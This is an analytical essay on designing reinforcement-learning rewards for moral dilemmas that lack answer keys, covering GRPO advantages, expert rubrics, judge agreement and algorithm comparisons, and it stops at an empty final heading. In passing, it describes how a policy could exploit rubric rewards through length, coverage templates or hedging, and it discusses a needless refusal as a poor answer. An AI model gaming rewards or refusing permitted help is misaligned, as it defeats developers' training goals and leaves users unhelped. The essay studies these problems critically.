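# Reward design for moral reasoning on dilemmas without ground-truth answers

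## Reinforcement learning when a moral question has no answer key

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve a large language model after its initial training on text. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is simple in mathematics and programming, where software can compare a result with a known answer or run code against tests. Some moral questions could be scored in a similar way. Nearly everyone agrees that a nurse should not steal from a patient, for example, and a dataset could record that. On contested dilemmas, though, informed and reasonable people defend different verdicts, and there is no answer key they would all accept. Reward design for moral reasoning is about what a developer could score in these cases instead of the verdict, and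 what a model learns from that score.

People already bring their dilemmas to chatbots, so many of them encounter whatever tone a model learns in training, whether confident or tentative.

### How scores change a model

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over the answers it could write to a given prompt. The reward is the number an answer receives. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical training loop. The policy starts as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and writes sixteen answers to each medical or scientific question. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, acts as the judge and scores all sixteen. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with a new batch of questions.

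The algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, apply it to moral dilemmas. Its central quantity is the group-relative advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The group is the set of answers to one prompt. An answer that scores above the group's average has a positive advantage and becomes more likely, while one that scores below becomes less likely. The group average replaces the separate network that other methods train to predict how much reward a prompt should yield. The advantage applies to the whole answer, so the update raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring answer, including its tone as well as its reasons. It takes many groups to separate the features that earn reward from those that merely appeared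 alongside them.

GRPO also limits changes to the policy in two ways. It clips each update, so an answer stops contributing once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction. It also penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on one scale, but it also discards the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a judge scores four answers to a dilemma at 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61. The mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Four answers to a maths problem, two right and two wrong, would also get advantages of +1 and −1.

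| Situation | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problem, two answers right | 0, 1, 0, 1 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Dilemma, near-tie | 0.60, 0.61, 0.60, 0.61 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| Dilemma, two poor answers and two good ones | 0.40, 0.41, 0.80, 0.81 | −1.02, −0.97, +0.97, +1.02 |
| Dilemma, exact tie | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

If the two answers at 0.61 are the ones with confident wording, and the judge gave them the extra hundredth for it, the policy gets as strong a push towards confidence as it would towards correct arithmetic. The drift penalty protects less than one might expect, because it has to counteract a gap of 2 in advantage when the judge's scores differed by only 0.01. A single higher-scoring answer gets even more weight. In a group of sixteen, with fifteen answers at 0.60 and one at 0.61, the answer at 0.61 has an advantage of about +3.9 and the others about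 −0.26 each.

This does harm only under two conditions. First, the judge's preference has to be consistent. If the extra hundredths in its scores are random, they push in different directions in different groups and largely cancel over thousands of groups. Second, the scores in a group have to be nearly tied. In a group with two good answers and two poor ones, the same extra hundredth moves an advantage by only about 0.05. Near-ties are probably common on contested dilemmas, since answers with opposite verdicts can deserve similar scores.

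All of this follows from the formula, but only experiments can show whether real judges prefer confident wording. The closest warning in Gunjal and colleagues is that reward models built from human preferences tend to overfit to answer length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

### A dilemma and four answers

Suppose a son asks a language model whether he should tell his mother that she has terminal cancer. The doctors have told him, but she does not know, and she once asked not to hear bad news.

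There are good reasons to tell her. Without the prognosis she cannot settle her affairs, choose sensibly between treatments or say goodbye, and if he stays silent he will probably end up lying to her before long. But telling her would override her request about her own life, for reasons that may be partly his own. Part of the difficulty is that he does not know whether she has changed her mind or already suspects the truth.

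Four answers cover most of what a model might write back.

- The firm verdict: "You should tell her. She has a right to know that she is dying, and keeping it from her is a deception."
- The reasoned leaning: "I lean towards telling her, after asking whether she still feels as she did. She made that request once, and there are decisions now that only she can take. I'm not sure of this. If she turned the subject away when you raised it, I would leave it there."
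- The survey: "There are serious considerations on both sides. Her wish deserves respect. So does her interest in planning the time she has, and secrecy can be a heavy strain on a family. Only you can weigh these."
- The refusal: "I can't advise on personal medical matters. Please speak to her care team."

The firm verdict and the reasoned leaning favor the same side, so any difference in their scores comes from how firmly they state the view and how they argue for it.

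A verifiable reward needs a known answer to check against. Gunjal and colleagues write it as match(y, ŷ), which equals 1 when the model's answer ŷ agrees with the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. The son's question has no agreed y, but a developer could still choose one. If the key is "tell her", the firm verdict and the reasoned leaning each receive a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1, while the survey and the refusal each receive a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1. The reasoned leaning gets no extra credit for including doubt, and the survey scores as badly as the refusal even though it might help the son think. Training also teaches the policy the key writer's opinion in the same way it would teach a fact.

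If the answer key is "do not tell her", all four answers earn 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If a fifth answer recommends silence for a foolish reason, such as that the conversation would be awkward, it alone earns 1 and gets an advantage of +2.

### Morality as a set of labels

Early machine ethics datasets did have answer keys. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS in 2020. It tests moral judgment by having a model read a description of a situation and predict its label. Zhang and colleagues group it with Delphi and Scruples, two 2021 projects, as work that framed ethics largely as judging or classifying outcomes.

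Labels were reasonable for much of the material in ETHICS. *MoReBench* (2025), a later benchmark that replaces labels with expert checklists, places ETHICS among explorations of shared values, and where people do share a value, a label records real agreement. Zhang and colleagues object on practical grounds that binary labels and acceptability judgments are sparse and subjective, and so transfer poorly to reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. In the son's case, a yes-or-no label carries a single bit, which can teach a model which side to choose but can't represent the mother's old request or the decisions she still has to make. A model can also match the label by guessing.

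Labels are still useful for settled cases. After training makes a model more open about dilemmas, it should still get the easy questions right, and a labelled set is a simple way to check this.

### Right answers that nobody can check

A moral question with no answer key may still have an answer. Moral realists, who hold that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, would say it does, and they have a case. The number of people who crossed London Bridge on a particular day in 1750 is an exact figure that nobody can recover, and disagreement about it would not make it a matter of taste. Slavery once had learned defenders, and on the realist view they were wrong. A reward built from educated opinion in their day would have trained a model to make the same mistake.

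*MoReBench* rests on the weaker claim that dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. A realist can accept this, because two people can each defend a verdict on the evidence they have even though one of them is mistaken. A pluralist goes further and holds that some dilemmas remain unresolved even after every fact and argument has been considered, because the goods at stake can't be measured on a common scale. On this view, the mother's wish and her chance to prepare for death might be two such goods.

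The disagreement makes little difference to the engineering, because a match function can't use a true answer that no one can check. It does affect what a developer should hope to see. A realist should want the model's doubt about the son's question to shrink as the arguments improve, and has some reason to train on settled cases in the hope that the learning carries over to hard ones. A pluralist might count it as a loss if every sampled answer recommended disclosure, however good the reasoning. Neither should mistake missing facts for moral difficulty, since the son could find out part of what he doesn't know by asking his mother how much she wants to hear.

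### What a developer can score instead

A developer can use majority opinion in place of an answer key by surveying people about the son's case and rewarding the most common verdict. If 60 per cent favour telling her, a careful argument against telling her gets the same zero reward as a blunder. A gentler version rewards the model for matching the 60–40 split, which trains it to report opinion.

Developers can also assign the model a moral theory. They instruct it to reason as a utilitarian, who considers only the effects on everyone's welfare, or as a Kantian, who would give heavy weight to the deception itself. It is easier to check whether the verdict follows from the assigned theory than whether it is right. But someone still has to choose the theory, and people who disagree about the mother will often disagree about which theory to use.

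Scoring the quality of the reasoning means ignoring the verdict and checking whether the model noticed the mother's request, asked what had changed since, and reached a conclusion that follows from its reasoning. This is attractive because it can reward good answers on both sides. But it requires deciding beforehand what good reasoning contains, and a long answer that mentions every consideration might score well.

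A developer can also reward self-agreement, which requires no outside opinion on the case. The policy receives a reward for giving the same judgment when the son's question is reworded or its options are reordered. Careful thinkers tend to pass this test, but so do people with a fixed prejudice and models that always refuse.

The least demanding option is a judge's approval. As a baseline, Gunjal and colleagues have a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10, then rescale the rating to between 0 and 1 and use it as the reward. Anything that influences the judge affects the reward, including things the developer never considered. A coarse scale does not help either, because a group split evenly between sevens and eights gives the same −1s and +1s as the near-tie above.

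Working systems often combine these. For example, a judge may apply a checklist that human experts wrote. The reward then reflects both the experts' idea of good reasoning and the judge's errors in recognising it.

### Openness and hedging

Decisiveness is how readily a model commits to one verdict, whether or not it has good grounds. The firm verdict is very decisive, and the reasoned leaning is somewhat decisive. Calibrated openness means holding a view only as firmly as the reasons allow, saying what would change it, and staying firm where the case is settled. A response can show both qualities, as the reasoned leaning does by giving the son a recommendation he can act on and telling him what would count against it.

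Hedging is cautious wording that does not track how uncertain the question is, but it looks like openness from the outside. That one answer is not enough to tell whether the survey is hedging, because the case is close and a model might have good grounds for leaving the choice to the son.

Changing the facts of the dilemma can distinguish calibrated openness from hedging. Suppose the son wants to keep his mother from learning that she is dying so that she won't change her will. Nearly everyone would say he must not do that. A model with calibrated openness would say so firmly, while a model that hedges would still give a balanced survey and count the son's financial interests as a consideration. Or suppose the mother asks her son whether she is dying. Most of the case for silence rested on her not wanting to know, so a model that responds to the reasons should now lean more strongly toward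 telling her.

Calibrated openness is therefore a pattern across cases, but GRPO compares answers to a single prompt. Its advantage formula doesn't compare the model's firmness about the will with its firmness about the original question, so the judge or checklist must supply the pattern by rewarding doubt on one prompt and firmness on the other. Because GRPO amplifies small reward gaps, a judge with a blanket preference for modest phrasing would train hedging, just as a preference for confident phrasing would train overconfidence.

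The refusal fits neither category because it contains no view, firm or tentative. A developer who mistakes it for humility will end up with a model that can't help the son.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Two of the leading developers have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is a 79-page constitution for its model Claude, released in January 2026, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, meaning that Claude should present balanced perspectives and refrain from advocacy. The analysis compares this to the political liberalism of the philosopher John Rawls, who looked for principles that citizens with very different outlooks could all accept. It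 also raises doubts about how widely the idea applies, since many ethical traditions put family or collective harmony ahead of individual autonomy. In the son's case, a family from such a tradition may find it obvious that he should keep quiet, so an answer that opens with the mother's right to know already favors individual autonomy.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as guidance organised around five values, two of which bear directly on contested ethics. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to passages of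 the Spec quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines that person's agency. The model may raise considerations the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will conclude as a decision the user has already made.

Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, sees the two documents as different in kind. OpenAI's consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's emphasizes character and virtue.

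Of the four answers, the refusal fares worst under both texts. OpenAI's wording seems to suit the reasoned leaning best, because that answer makes its uncertainty clear and gives the son something to reflect on. A strict reading of professional reticence favors the survey. But Lawfare describes reticence as a rule for political and social controversies, and a question about one's own mother is private, so reticence may permit a leaning too. The son also has a better claim to a straight opinion if he says he wants one, since users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles, as Mowshowitz notes.

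A published text affects training only once someone turns it into scores. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* describes how Anthropic did this with an earlier, shorter list of principles, using an automated process that rewarded outputs in line with the list and penalised departures from it. Such a process depends more on how well the text guides the judge as cases get harder. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, and so don't teach a model what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A judge working from such examples would have enough guidance to mark down the refusal, but much less for ranking the survey against the reasoned leaning, and might score those two only a hundredth of a point apart.

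## How a moral checklist becomes a reward

A judge's standards drift less when someone has written out beforehand what a good answer to the question should contain. Researchers call this list a rubric and each item on it a criterion. Experts read a dilemma, write the criteria and give each one a weight. The policy answers the dilemma, and a judge decides yes or no on each criterion. A formula then combines those decisions with the weights into a single reward. The choice of formula can determine whether training favours answers that give a firm verdict or answers that survey the issue.

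Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat rubrics and the constitutions that AI companies publish as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution sets criteria before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric narrows them to that prompt. For example, a constitution might include "respect people's wishes", and a rubric for the son's question can then include an item on whether the answer took account of his mother's request not to hear bad news.

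### What the experts write

*MoReBench* has rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. In about 59 per cent of the cases, a person wants advice, such as whether to leave a teaching career. In the rest, an AI has to act by itself. For example, an AI chess tutor has to decide whether to give its students fewer hints. The dilemmas offer two possible actions, so the format already encourages choosing one.

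Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria, and nearly two thirds hold a doctorate. Twenty-nine are from the United States, nine from the United Kingdom, two from India and one from Korea. Nationality is a rough guide to moral outlook, but probably few of them would have argued that a son should naturally shield his mother.

Experts were instructed to write at least 20 criteria per case, and the average was 23. Each criterion was supposed to test only one thing, not rely on a named moral theory, and describe something that most good answers would contain, whichever side they take. A second expert then reviewed every rubric and could add, edit or remove criteria, including any that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject.

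Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. A weight of +3 means that an answer is "fundamentally flawed or incomplete" if it doesn't meet the criterion, and +1 marks a nice extra. A weight of −1 marks a minor fault, such as a tangent, and −3 marks an error that makes the answer harmful or ruins its reasoning. The experts mostly described what they wanted to see, so fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight.

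They also sorted the criteria into five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Relevant considerations and hidden assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | How the considerations weigh against each other | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Available options, actions and their implications | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Systematic, well-supported reasoning | 13.1% |
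| Harmless outcome | No illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

An answer can earn most of these points whichever side it takes, and many without taking a side. The instructions allow a criterion to accept an answer that ends by explaining the trade-offs, mainly in advice cases. A criterion may specify the right conclusion when an AI has to act or when all reasonable arguments agree.

One rubric that the benchmark prints in full shows how an author used this freedom. The leader of a Himalayan expedition has a last chance to collect medical data near the summit, but the team's strongest climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric gives +3 for a clear conclusion about whether to go on, +3 for explaining how the reasoning supports that conclusion, and +2 for confirming that it fits the values in the analysis. It also gives −3 for claiming that either option is universally correct.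 The ideal answer therefore takes a position without claiming certainty, much like the reasoned leaning. Because this is an advice case, the author could have accepted an open ending but did not. An answer like the survey would miss 8 of the 45 positive points.

### A judge's yes or no

The judge reads an answer and one criterion and must return yes or no without explanation. To find out how far to trust these decisions, the benchmark's team collected answers from three models on 100 cases and had two experts grade each answer on each criterion, which produced 7,176 pairs of grades. The experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

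The team then compared several candidate judges with one of the two experts, picked at random, using macro-F1. This measure scores a judge separately on yes and no decisions and averages the two, so that the more common decision doesn't dominate. To be cautious, the team ranked judges by their worst result across five subsets of the data. GPT-5 came first at 77.5, followed by GPT-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download, at 76.3. The team chose GPT-oss-120b because the run cost $1.91, compared with $156 for GPT-5.

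The second expert, scored the same way against the first, reached a macro-F1 of only 74.9 over the whole set, slightly below the best judges. That score is hard to reconcile with the kappa of 0.75. When two graders say yes equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) ÷ 2, so a kappa of 0.75 should come with a macro-F1 of about 87.5. A macro-F1 of 74.9 fits a kappa of about 0.5, which statisticians usually call moderate. If the lower kappa is closer to the truth, trained philosophers often disagree about whether an answer has met a criterion, even setting aside whether the criterion is a good one.

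Training requires far more grading than a benchmark does. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5 too slow and expensive, so they trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its decisions. The small model matched GPT-5 about 87 per cent of the time on the main benchmark and 69 per cent of the time on a companion set, where answers must follow an assigned moral theory.

### Scoring the four answers

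Suppose an expert writes five criteria for the son's question. An answer gets +3 for taking his mother's request into account and +3 for recognising that silence would deprive her of honesty or the chance to plan. It gets +2 for weighing the two against each other, +2 for suggesting a next step, and −2 for treating one side as obviously right.

The original firm verdict never mentions her request, so it needs a fuller version to compete with the other three answers, which stay the same. The new version reads: "She did ask not to hear bad news. But obviously you should tell her. Hiding it is a deception, and she has affairs to settle. Ask her doctor to join you this week." A generous judge counts the refusal's "speak to her care team" as a next step.

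Zhang and colleagues compute the reward for training as follows:

reward = (weight of positive criteria met ÷ total positive weight) − (weight of negative criteria met ÷ total negative weight)

The negative weights count here as absolute values, so the reward runs from −1 to 1. *MoReBench* scores answers differently. An answer earns credit for each positive criterion it meets and each negative one it avoids, and its score is that credit as a share of the total weight.

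| | Firm verdict | Reasoned leaning | Survey | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her request (+3) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cost of silence (+3) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weighs the two (+2) | no | yes | no | no |
| Next step (+2) | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Calls one side obvious (−2) | yes | no | no | no |
| Positive share alone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Training reward | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
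| Benchmark score | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The firm verdict earns 8 of the 10 positive points, more than the survey. But it also meets the only negative criterion, so it loses 2 ÷ 2 = 1, and its score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, below the refusal's. Under the benchmark's rule, the same judge decisions give the firm verdict and the survey equal scores.

In a GRPO group of these four answers, the firm verdict has an advantage of −1.34 and the survey +0.45, so training makes the survey more likely. Without the word "obviously", the firm verdict's advantage would be +0.51 and the survey's −0.17, and training would make the firm verdict more likely instead.

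When a rubric has only one negative criterion, the formula divides that criterion's weight by itself, so the weight of −2 has no effect here. A −1 or a −3 would also lower the reward by a full point, which erases the expert's distinction between a slight fault and a critical one. A single criterion also lacks the protection that a long list gives against the judge's mistakes. One wrong decision on it moves the reward by half its range, compared with a barely noticeable change when the mistake is on one of twenty positive criteria.

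Lone negatives can't be rare, since the benchmark averages only about two negative criteria per case. Over the whole collection, negative criteria hold about a tenth of the total weight, yet the training formula gives them half the range of the reward. (If a case has none, the second fraction is zero over zero, and the programmer has to decide what that means.)

The expedition rubric has two negative criteria, both at −3, so the effect is milder. A categorical claim lowers the reward by 0.5, and a clear conclusion raises it by about 0.07. An open ending like the survey's would lower it by about 0.18. The benchmark's own rule reverses the order of the two penalties, deducting 0.06 for the categorical claim and 0.16 for the open ending. The same checklist and judge can therefore push a model away from overconfidence or openness, depending on where the formula divides.

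The harsher formula is defensible for the other −3 criterion in that rubric, which penalizes advising the team to leave the sick climber behind. A developer may well want something close to a veto on that advice. The problem is that the formula applies the same near-veto to a tone of voice.

### One score or many

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of combining criteria on their medical and scientific questions. In one, explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately, and a formula adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets and divides by the total weight. They phrase faults as things to avoid, such as "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer with a fault loses only the credit for that criterion. On the son's rubric, this gives the same scores as the benchmark's rule.

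In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list, with labels such as "essential" and "optional" instead of numbers, and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to tune weights, and the judge can notice when two criteria overlap or when one hardly matters in this instance. But a developer can no longer see which criterion lowered the firm verdict's rating. A judge's preference for confident or modest wording can also affect the rating directly, whereas in explicit aggregation it can only do so through yes-or-no decisions.

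Implicit aggregation did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists written by physicians, it beat a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31 per cent in relative terms. Checklists also helped judges of every size pick the answer physicians preferred, and they helped small judges most. A single generic checklist for all prompts did worse than checklists written for each prompt.

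These results come from fields with reference answers, and they depended heavily on those answers. When a language model wrote the rubrics with a reference answer in view, the trained policy scored 35.9 per cent on a HealthBench subset, compared with 32.0 per cent without one. Rubrics written by human physicians gave 34.8 per cent, so the rubrics needed some outside source of expertise, though not necessarily a human author. A contested dilemma has no reference answer. An expert can supply a list of considerations, but what belongs on that list is less settled than the dose of a drug.

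In medicine, the policy scored 37.2 per cent whether or not the rubrics listed faults. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the model writing the rubrics was poor at predicting which mistakes a policy would make. The result gives little reason to expect the same of moral rubrics, where human experts choose the faults and the training formula can give them half the reward's range.

### Length

Any checklist favours long answers, because each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-corrected score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by its average length in characters. The benchmark mainly grades thinking traces, the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. The correction changes the ranking a good deal. GPT-5's traces scored 61.3 at about 3,900 characters, and Claude Opus 4.1's scored 50.9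 at about 1,270. After the correction, GPT-5 scores 15.7 and Claude scores 40.0.

The benchmark applies this length adjustment only to averages, when comparing models. If it were used to reward single answers, a policy would soon learn to write almost nothing. The refusal to the son is 74 characters long, so its score would go from 0.33 to 4.5. The reasoned leaning has a perfect score but is 253 characters long, so it would get only 4.0.

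### A test of neutrality

A rubric that subtly favours one verdict acts as a hidden answer key. *MoReBench* tested for this on 30 cases. Six experts wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and five others wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The judge gave the two high-quality sets average scores of 0.53 and 0.55. The p-value was 0.56, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance more than half the time. The paper concludes that its rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

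The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. The expedition rubric could strongly favour turning back while another case's rubric just as strongly favoured the bolder course. Because the team assigned conclusions at random, each group of writers would be assigned the favoured side about half the time, so these tilts would cancel and the two averages would still be close. Detecting such tilts would require measuring the size of the gap on each case, regardless of its direction.

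The test also doesn't include arguments for leaving the question open. The instructions in the appendix told writers to give a clear recommendation about what someone should do, and high-quality reasoning had to lead to a "distinct conclusion" as well as show humility about difficult trade-offs. The test therefore doesn't show how a rubric treats a well-argued survey compared with a well-argued recommendation.

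The experts' scores are surprisingly low. Philosophers writing at their best got 53 to 55, while the tested models' final answers got 63 to 78, if the decimals are on the same scale as the benchmark's percentages, which the printed formula leaves unclear. The philosophers had about 500 words each, and most models wrote more. The score probably largely measures coverage, so a careful writer who picks the three considerations that matter will miss many checklist items. This explanation is more plausible than every tested model reasoning better than the people who train philosophers.

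### Claude and the "nuanced compromise"

In their thinking traces, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 met only 32 and 39 per cent of the "helpful outcome" criteria, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5. *MoReBench* attributes this to detached analysis that ends in a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. In its example, an AI must choose between giving away medical tests and selling them cheaply to pay for better ones. In the trace, Claude lists considerations on both sides and plans to give a balanced analysis. The judge finds no actionable step and marks the criterion as unmet.

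A model plans in its trace and may leave its recommendations for the answer, so this result is not necessarily a penalty for openness. In the final answers, by contrast, the two Claude models met 67 and 65 per cent of the same criteria, close to the average of 73. These were still the two lowest scores, but the two models also wrote the shortest answers, at less than half the average length, which could explain much of the remaining gap.

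The example shows why it matters where developers apply a rubric in training. If they score reasoning traces for actionable steps, they teach the model to settle on a recommendation while it is still thinking, when it could keep considering both options without any disadvantage to the user.

### Are the criteria too narrow?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many low scores on the benchmark come from how the experts wrote the criteria. They had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the 500 public cases against the benchmark's own instruction that a criterion should fit most good answers. When a criterion failed, GPT-5.4 proposed a broader version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced it. This changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The mean score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

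Some of the original criteria are narrow. In a case about refusing medication, one criterion requires the answer to explain that refusal "leaves your therapist with an unclear path forward", which a thoughtful answer could easily leave out. The new version of that criterion covers any practical implications for treatment and future care.

A criterion's wording can affect the score even when its content stays much the same. Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own rubrics, then matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria with similar content and scored both against the same answer. Answers met the human versions 81.4 per cent of the time and the model versions 89.4 per cent. In one pair, the human criterion was whether an answer "honestly" assesses if a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog, and the model's was whether it considers the dog's welfare and the suitability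 of campus life. The same answer failed the human criterion and passed the model's.

This is a strong case against reading the original scores as a measure of moral ability. It is less clear whether the rewritten rubrics would make a better reward. On the rewritten criteria, three high-scoring models rose from 58.5 to 96.3 per cent, and two much smaller ones from 54.1 to 94.4. Criteria that nearly every answer meets can still help train a weak model at the start. Later in training they produce groups of nearly tied scores, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain. Narrow criteria unfairly mark down good answers that take a different approach, but they still give different answers different scores.

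Besides changing the breadth of the criteria, the rewriting made two of the three examples that Zhu and Lazar print more balanced or more tentative. One original criterion favoured following the therapist's advice because of the precedent that ignoring it would set. Its replacement requires the answer to address the therapist's recommendation and consider the user's reasons for hesitating. Another was about when calming techniques would help a user who feels ill after taking drugs. Its replacement begins with recognising uncertainty about the cause of the symptoms.

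Their comparison of whole rubrics gave a broadly similar result. They took the 100 cases with the most points unique to the human rubrics, and compared each human list with lists by 11 models. Criteria about epistemic humility, meaning awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, appeared 829 times only in the models' lists and 285 times only in the human lists. These counts exaggerate the difference because the models contributed more unique criteria of every kind. Humility made up about 14 per cent of the model-only criteria and 11 per cent of the human-only ones. Its share was 12 percentage points higher in GPT-5.4's unique criteria than in the human ones, the same in Claude Opus 4.6's, and 5 points lower in Gemini 3 Flash's.

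Other differences are larger. Balanced framing of the dilemma accounts for about 10 per cent of model-only criteria and 4 per cent of human-only ones. Linking the reasoning to a conclusion accounts for 14 and 4 per cent, and actionable steps for 10 and 5. The human experts more often asked about particular consequences, such as damage to a career. Training a policy on the models' lists would therefore reward both balance and reaching a conclusion. The policy might learn to write a reasoned leaning, or it might learn a template with a paragraph for each side and a list of steps at the end.

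### The author's choice of faults

Changing one line of the son's rubric can reverse the order of the firm verdict and the survey. If the author replaces the −2 for calling one side obvious with a −2 for failing to recommend either course, the firm verdict scores 0.8, the survey scores −0.4, and the refusal drops to −0.8. If the author includes both faults at −2, each deducts half a point, and the scores are 0.3 for the firm verdict, 0.1 for the survey and −0.3 for the refusal.

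The reasoned leaning earns 1.0 under all three versions, so a policy that often writes such answers will learn to write more of them, whichever fault the checklist targets. But a weak policy may rarely write one, and if a group of answers contains none, the choice of faults to target determines which flawed answer training reinforces. The next section describes what a policy learned in practice from checklists of this kind.

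A rubric author who wants calibrated openness also has to change the list when the facts change. If the son wants to stop his mother from changing her will, an answer that condemns his plan would still lose a point under the original rubric for calling one side obvious. The author would have to remove that penalty and perhaps add +3 for saying plainly that the plan is wrong. A stock criterion such as "acknowledges uncertainty" has the same weakness, because a yes-or-no judge will accept "I'm not sure" as readily in the will case as in the original.

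## What models learn from checklist rewards

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on moral checklists as a training signal. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on *MoReBench* rubrics and compared five training algorithms. Scores rose under every one, but what the models learned is less clear. Part of the answer has to come from medicine and science, where researchers have looked more closely at how a model earns a higher checklist score.

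### Maximising reward or matching it

Zhang and colleagues asked whether training for moral reasoning needs an algorithm that preserves variety in a model's answers. If a dilemma has several defensible answers, such an algorithm might suit it better than one that converges on the highest-scoring answer.

Four of their five algorithms, PPO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO, are reward-maximising. In general form, they adjust the policy π to make this quantity as large as possible:

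average reward − λ × KL(π ‖ reference model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The fifth algorithm, FlowRL, is a distribution-matching method. It makes this quantity as small as possible:

KL(π ‖ exp(β × reward) ÷ Z)

Z is a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The policy should produce every answer with a probability that grows with the answer's reward, and β sets how steeply it grows.

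Suppose the model can give the son only two answers. One leans towards telling his mother and has a reward of 0.9, and the other leans towards silence and has a reward of 0.8. If a reward-maximising method with no drift penalty is run to its optimum, the policy always gives the first answer. FlowRL with β = 10 trains the policy towards odds of e^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, in favour of the first answer, so the policy would recommend silence about 27 per cent of the time. With β = 50 the odds are 148 to 1, and the policy would almost never recommend silence.

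The two objectives are similar. Multiplying out the second shows that FlowRL maximises average reward plus 1/β times the policy's entropy, a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The drift penalty in the first objective contains the same bonus, with λ in place of 1/β, but also pulls the policy towards answers the reference model already favours. The variety of answers left after training therefore depends on λ and β as well as on the type of algorithm, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the value of λ or β.

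### The scores

The table shows scores for one answer per case. The public cases are *MoReBench*'s main dilemmas, and the theory cases are the companion set with assigned moral theories.

| | Qwen, public | Llama, public | Qwen, theory | Llama, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
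| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral training does not inherently need a diversity-preserving algorithm. That conclusion rests mainly on DAPO's results. FlowRL, the diversity-preserving algorithm, beat PPO and GRPO in all eight columns, four of which average eight answers per case. It beat REINFORCE++ in five columns and tied in one. Without DAPO, FlowRL would have had the highest average.

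DAPO is a modified version of GRPO. Among other changes, it lets a single update raise the probability of an unlikely answer further than GRPO's clipping allows. Its designers made this change partly to stop a policy's answers from becoming too alike, so the best evidence against diversity methods comes from an algorithm that was itself partly designed to preserve diversity. In the table, DAPO beats GRPO by 0.13 to 0.21 but FlowRL by only 0.02 to 0.11. Since DAPO and GRPO both maximise reward, the details of an algorithm seem to have mattered more here than which family it belongs to. Without error margins or repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of the smaller gaps is due to chance.

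The experiment suggests that a good reward-maximising method can reach high rubric scores without an explicit diversity objective. It is unclear whether the resulting answers are any more open, because the experiment did not measure how firm the models' verdicts were or how the models behaved on settled cases.

### Which judge gave the scores?

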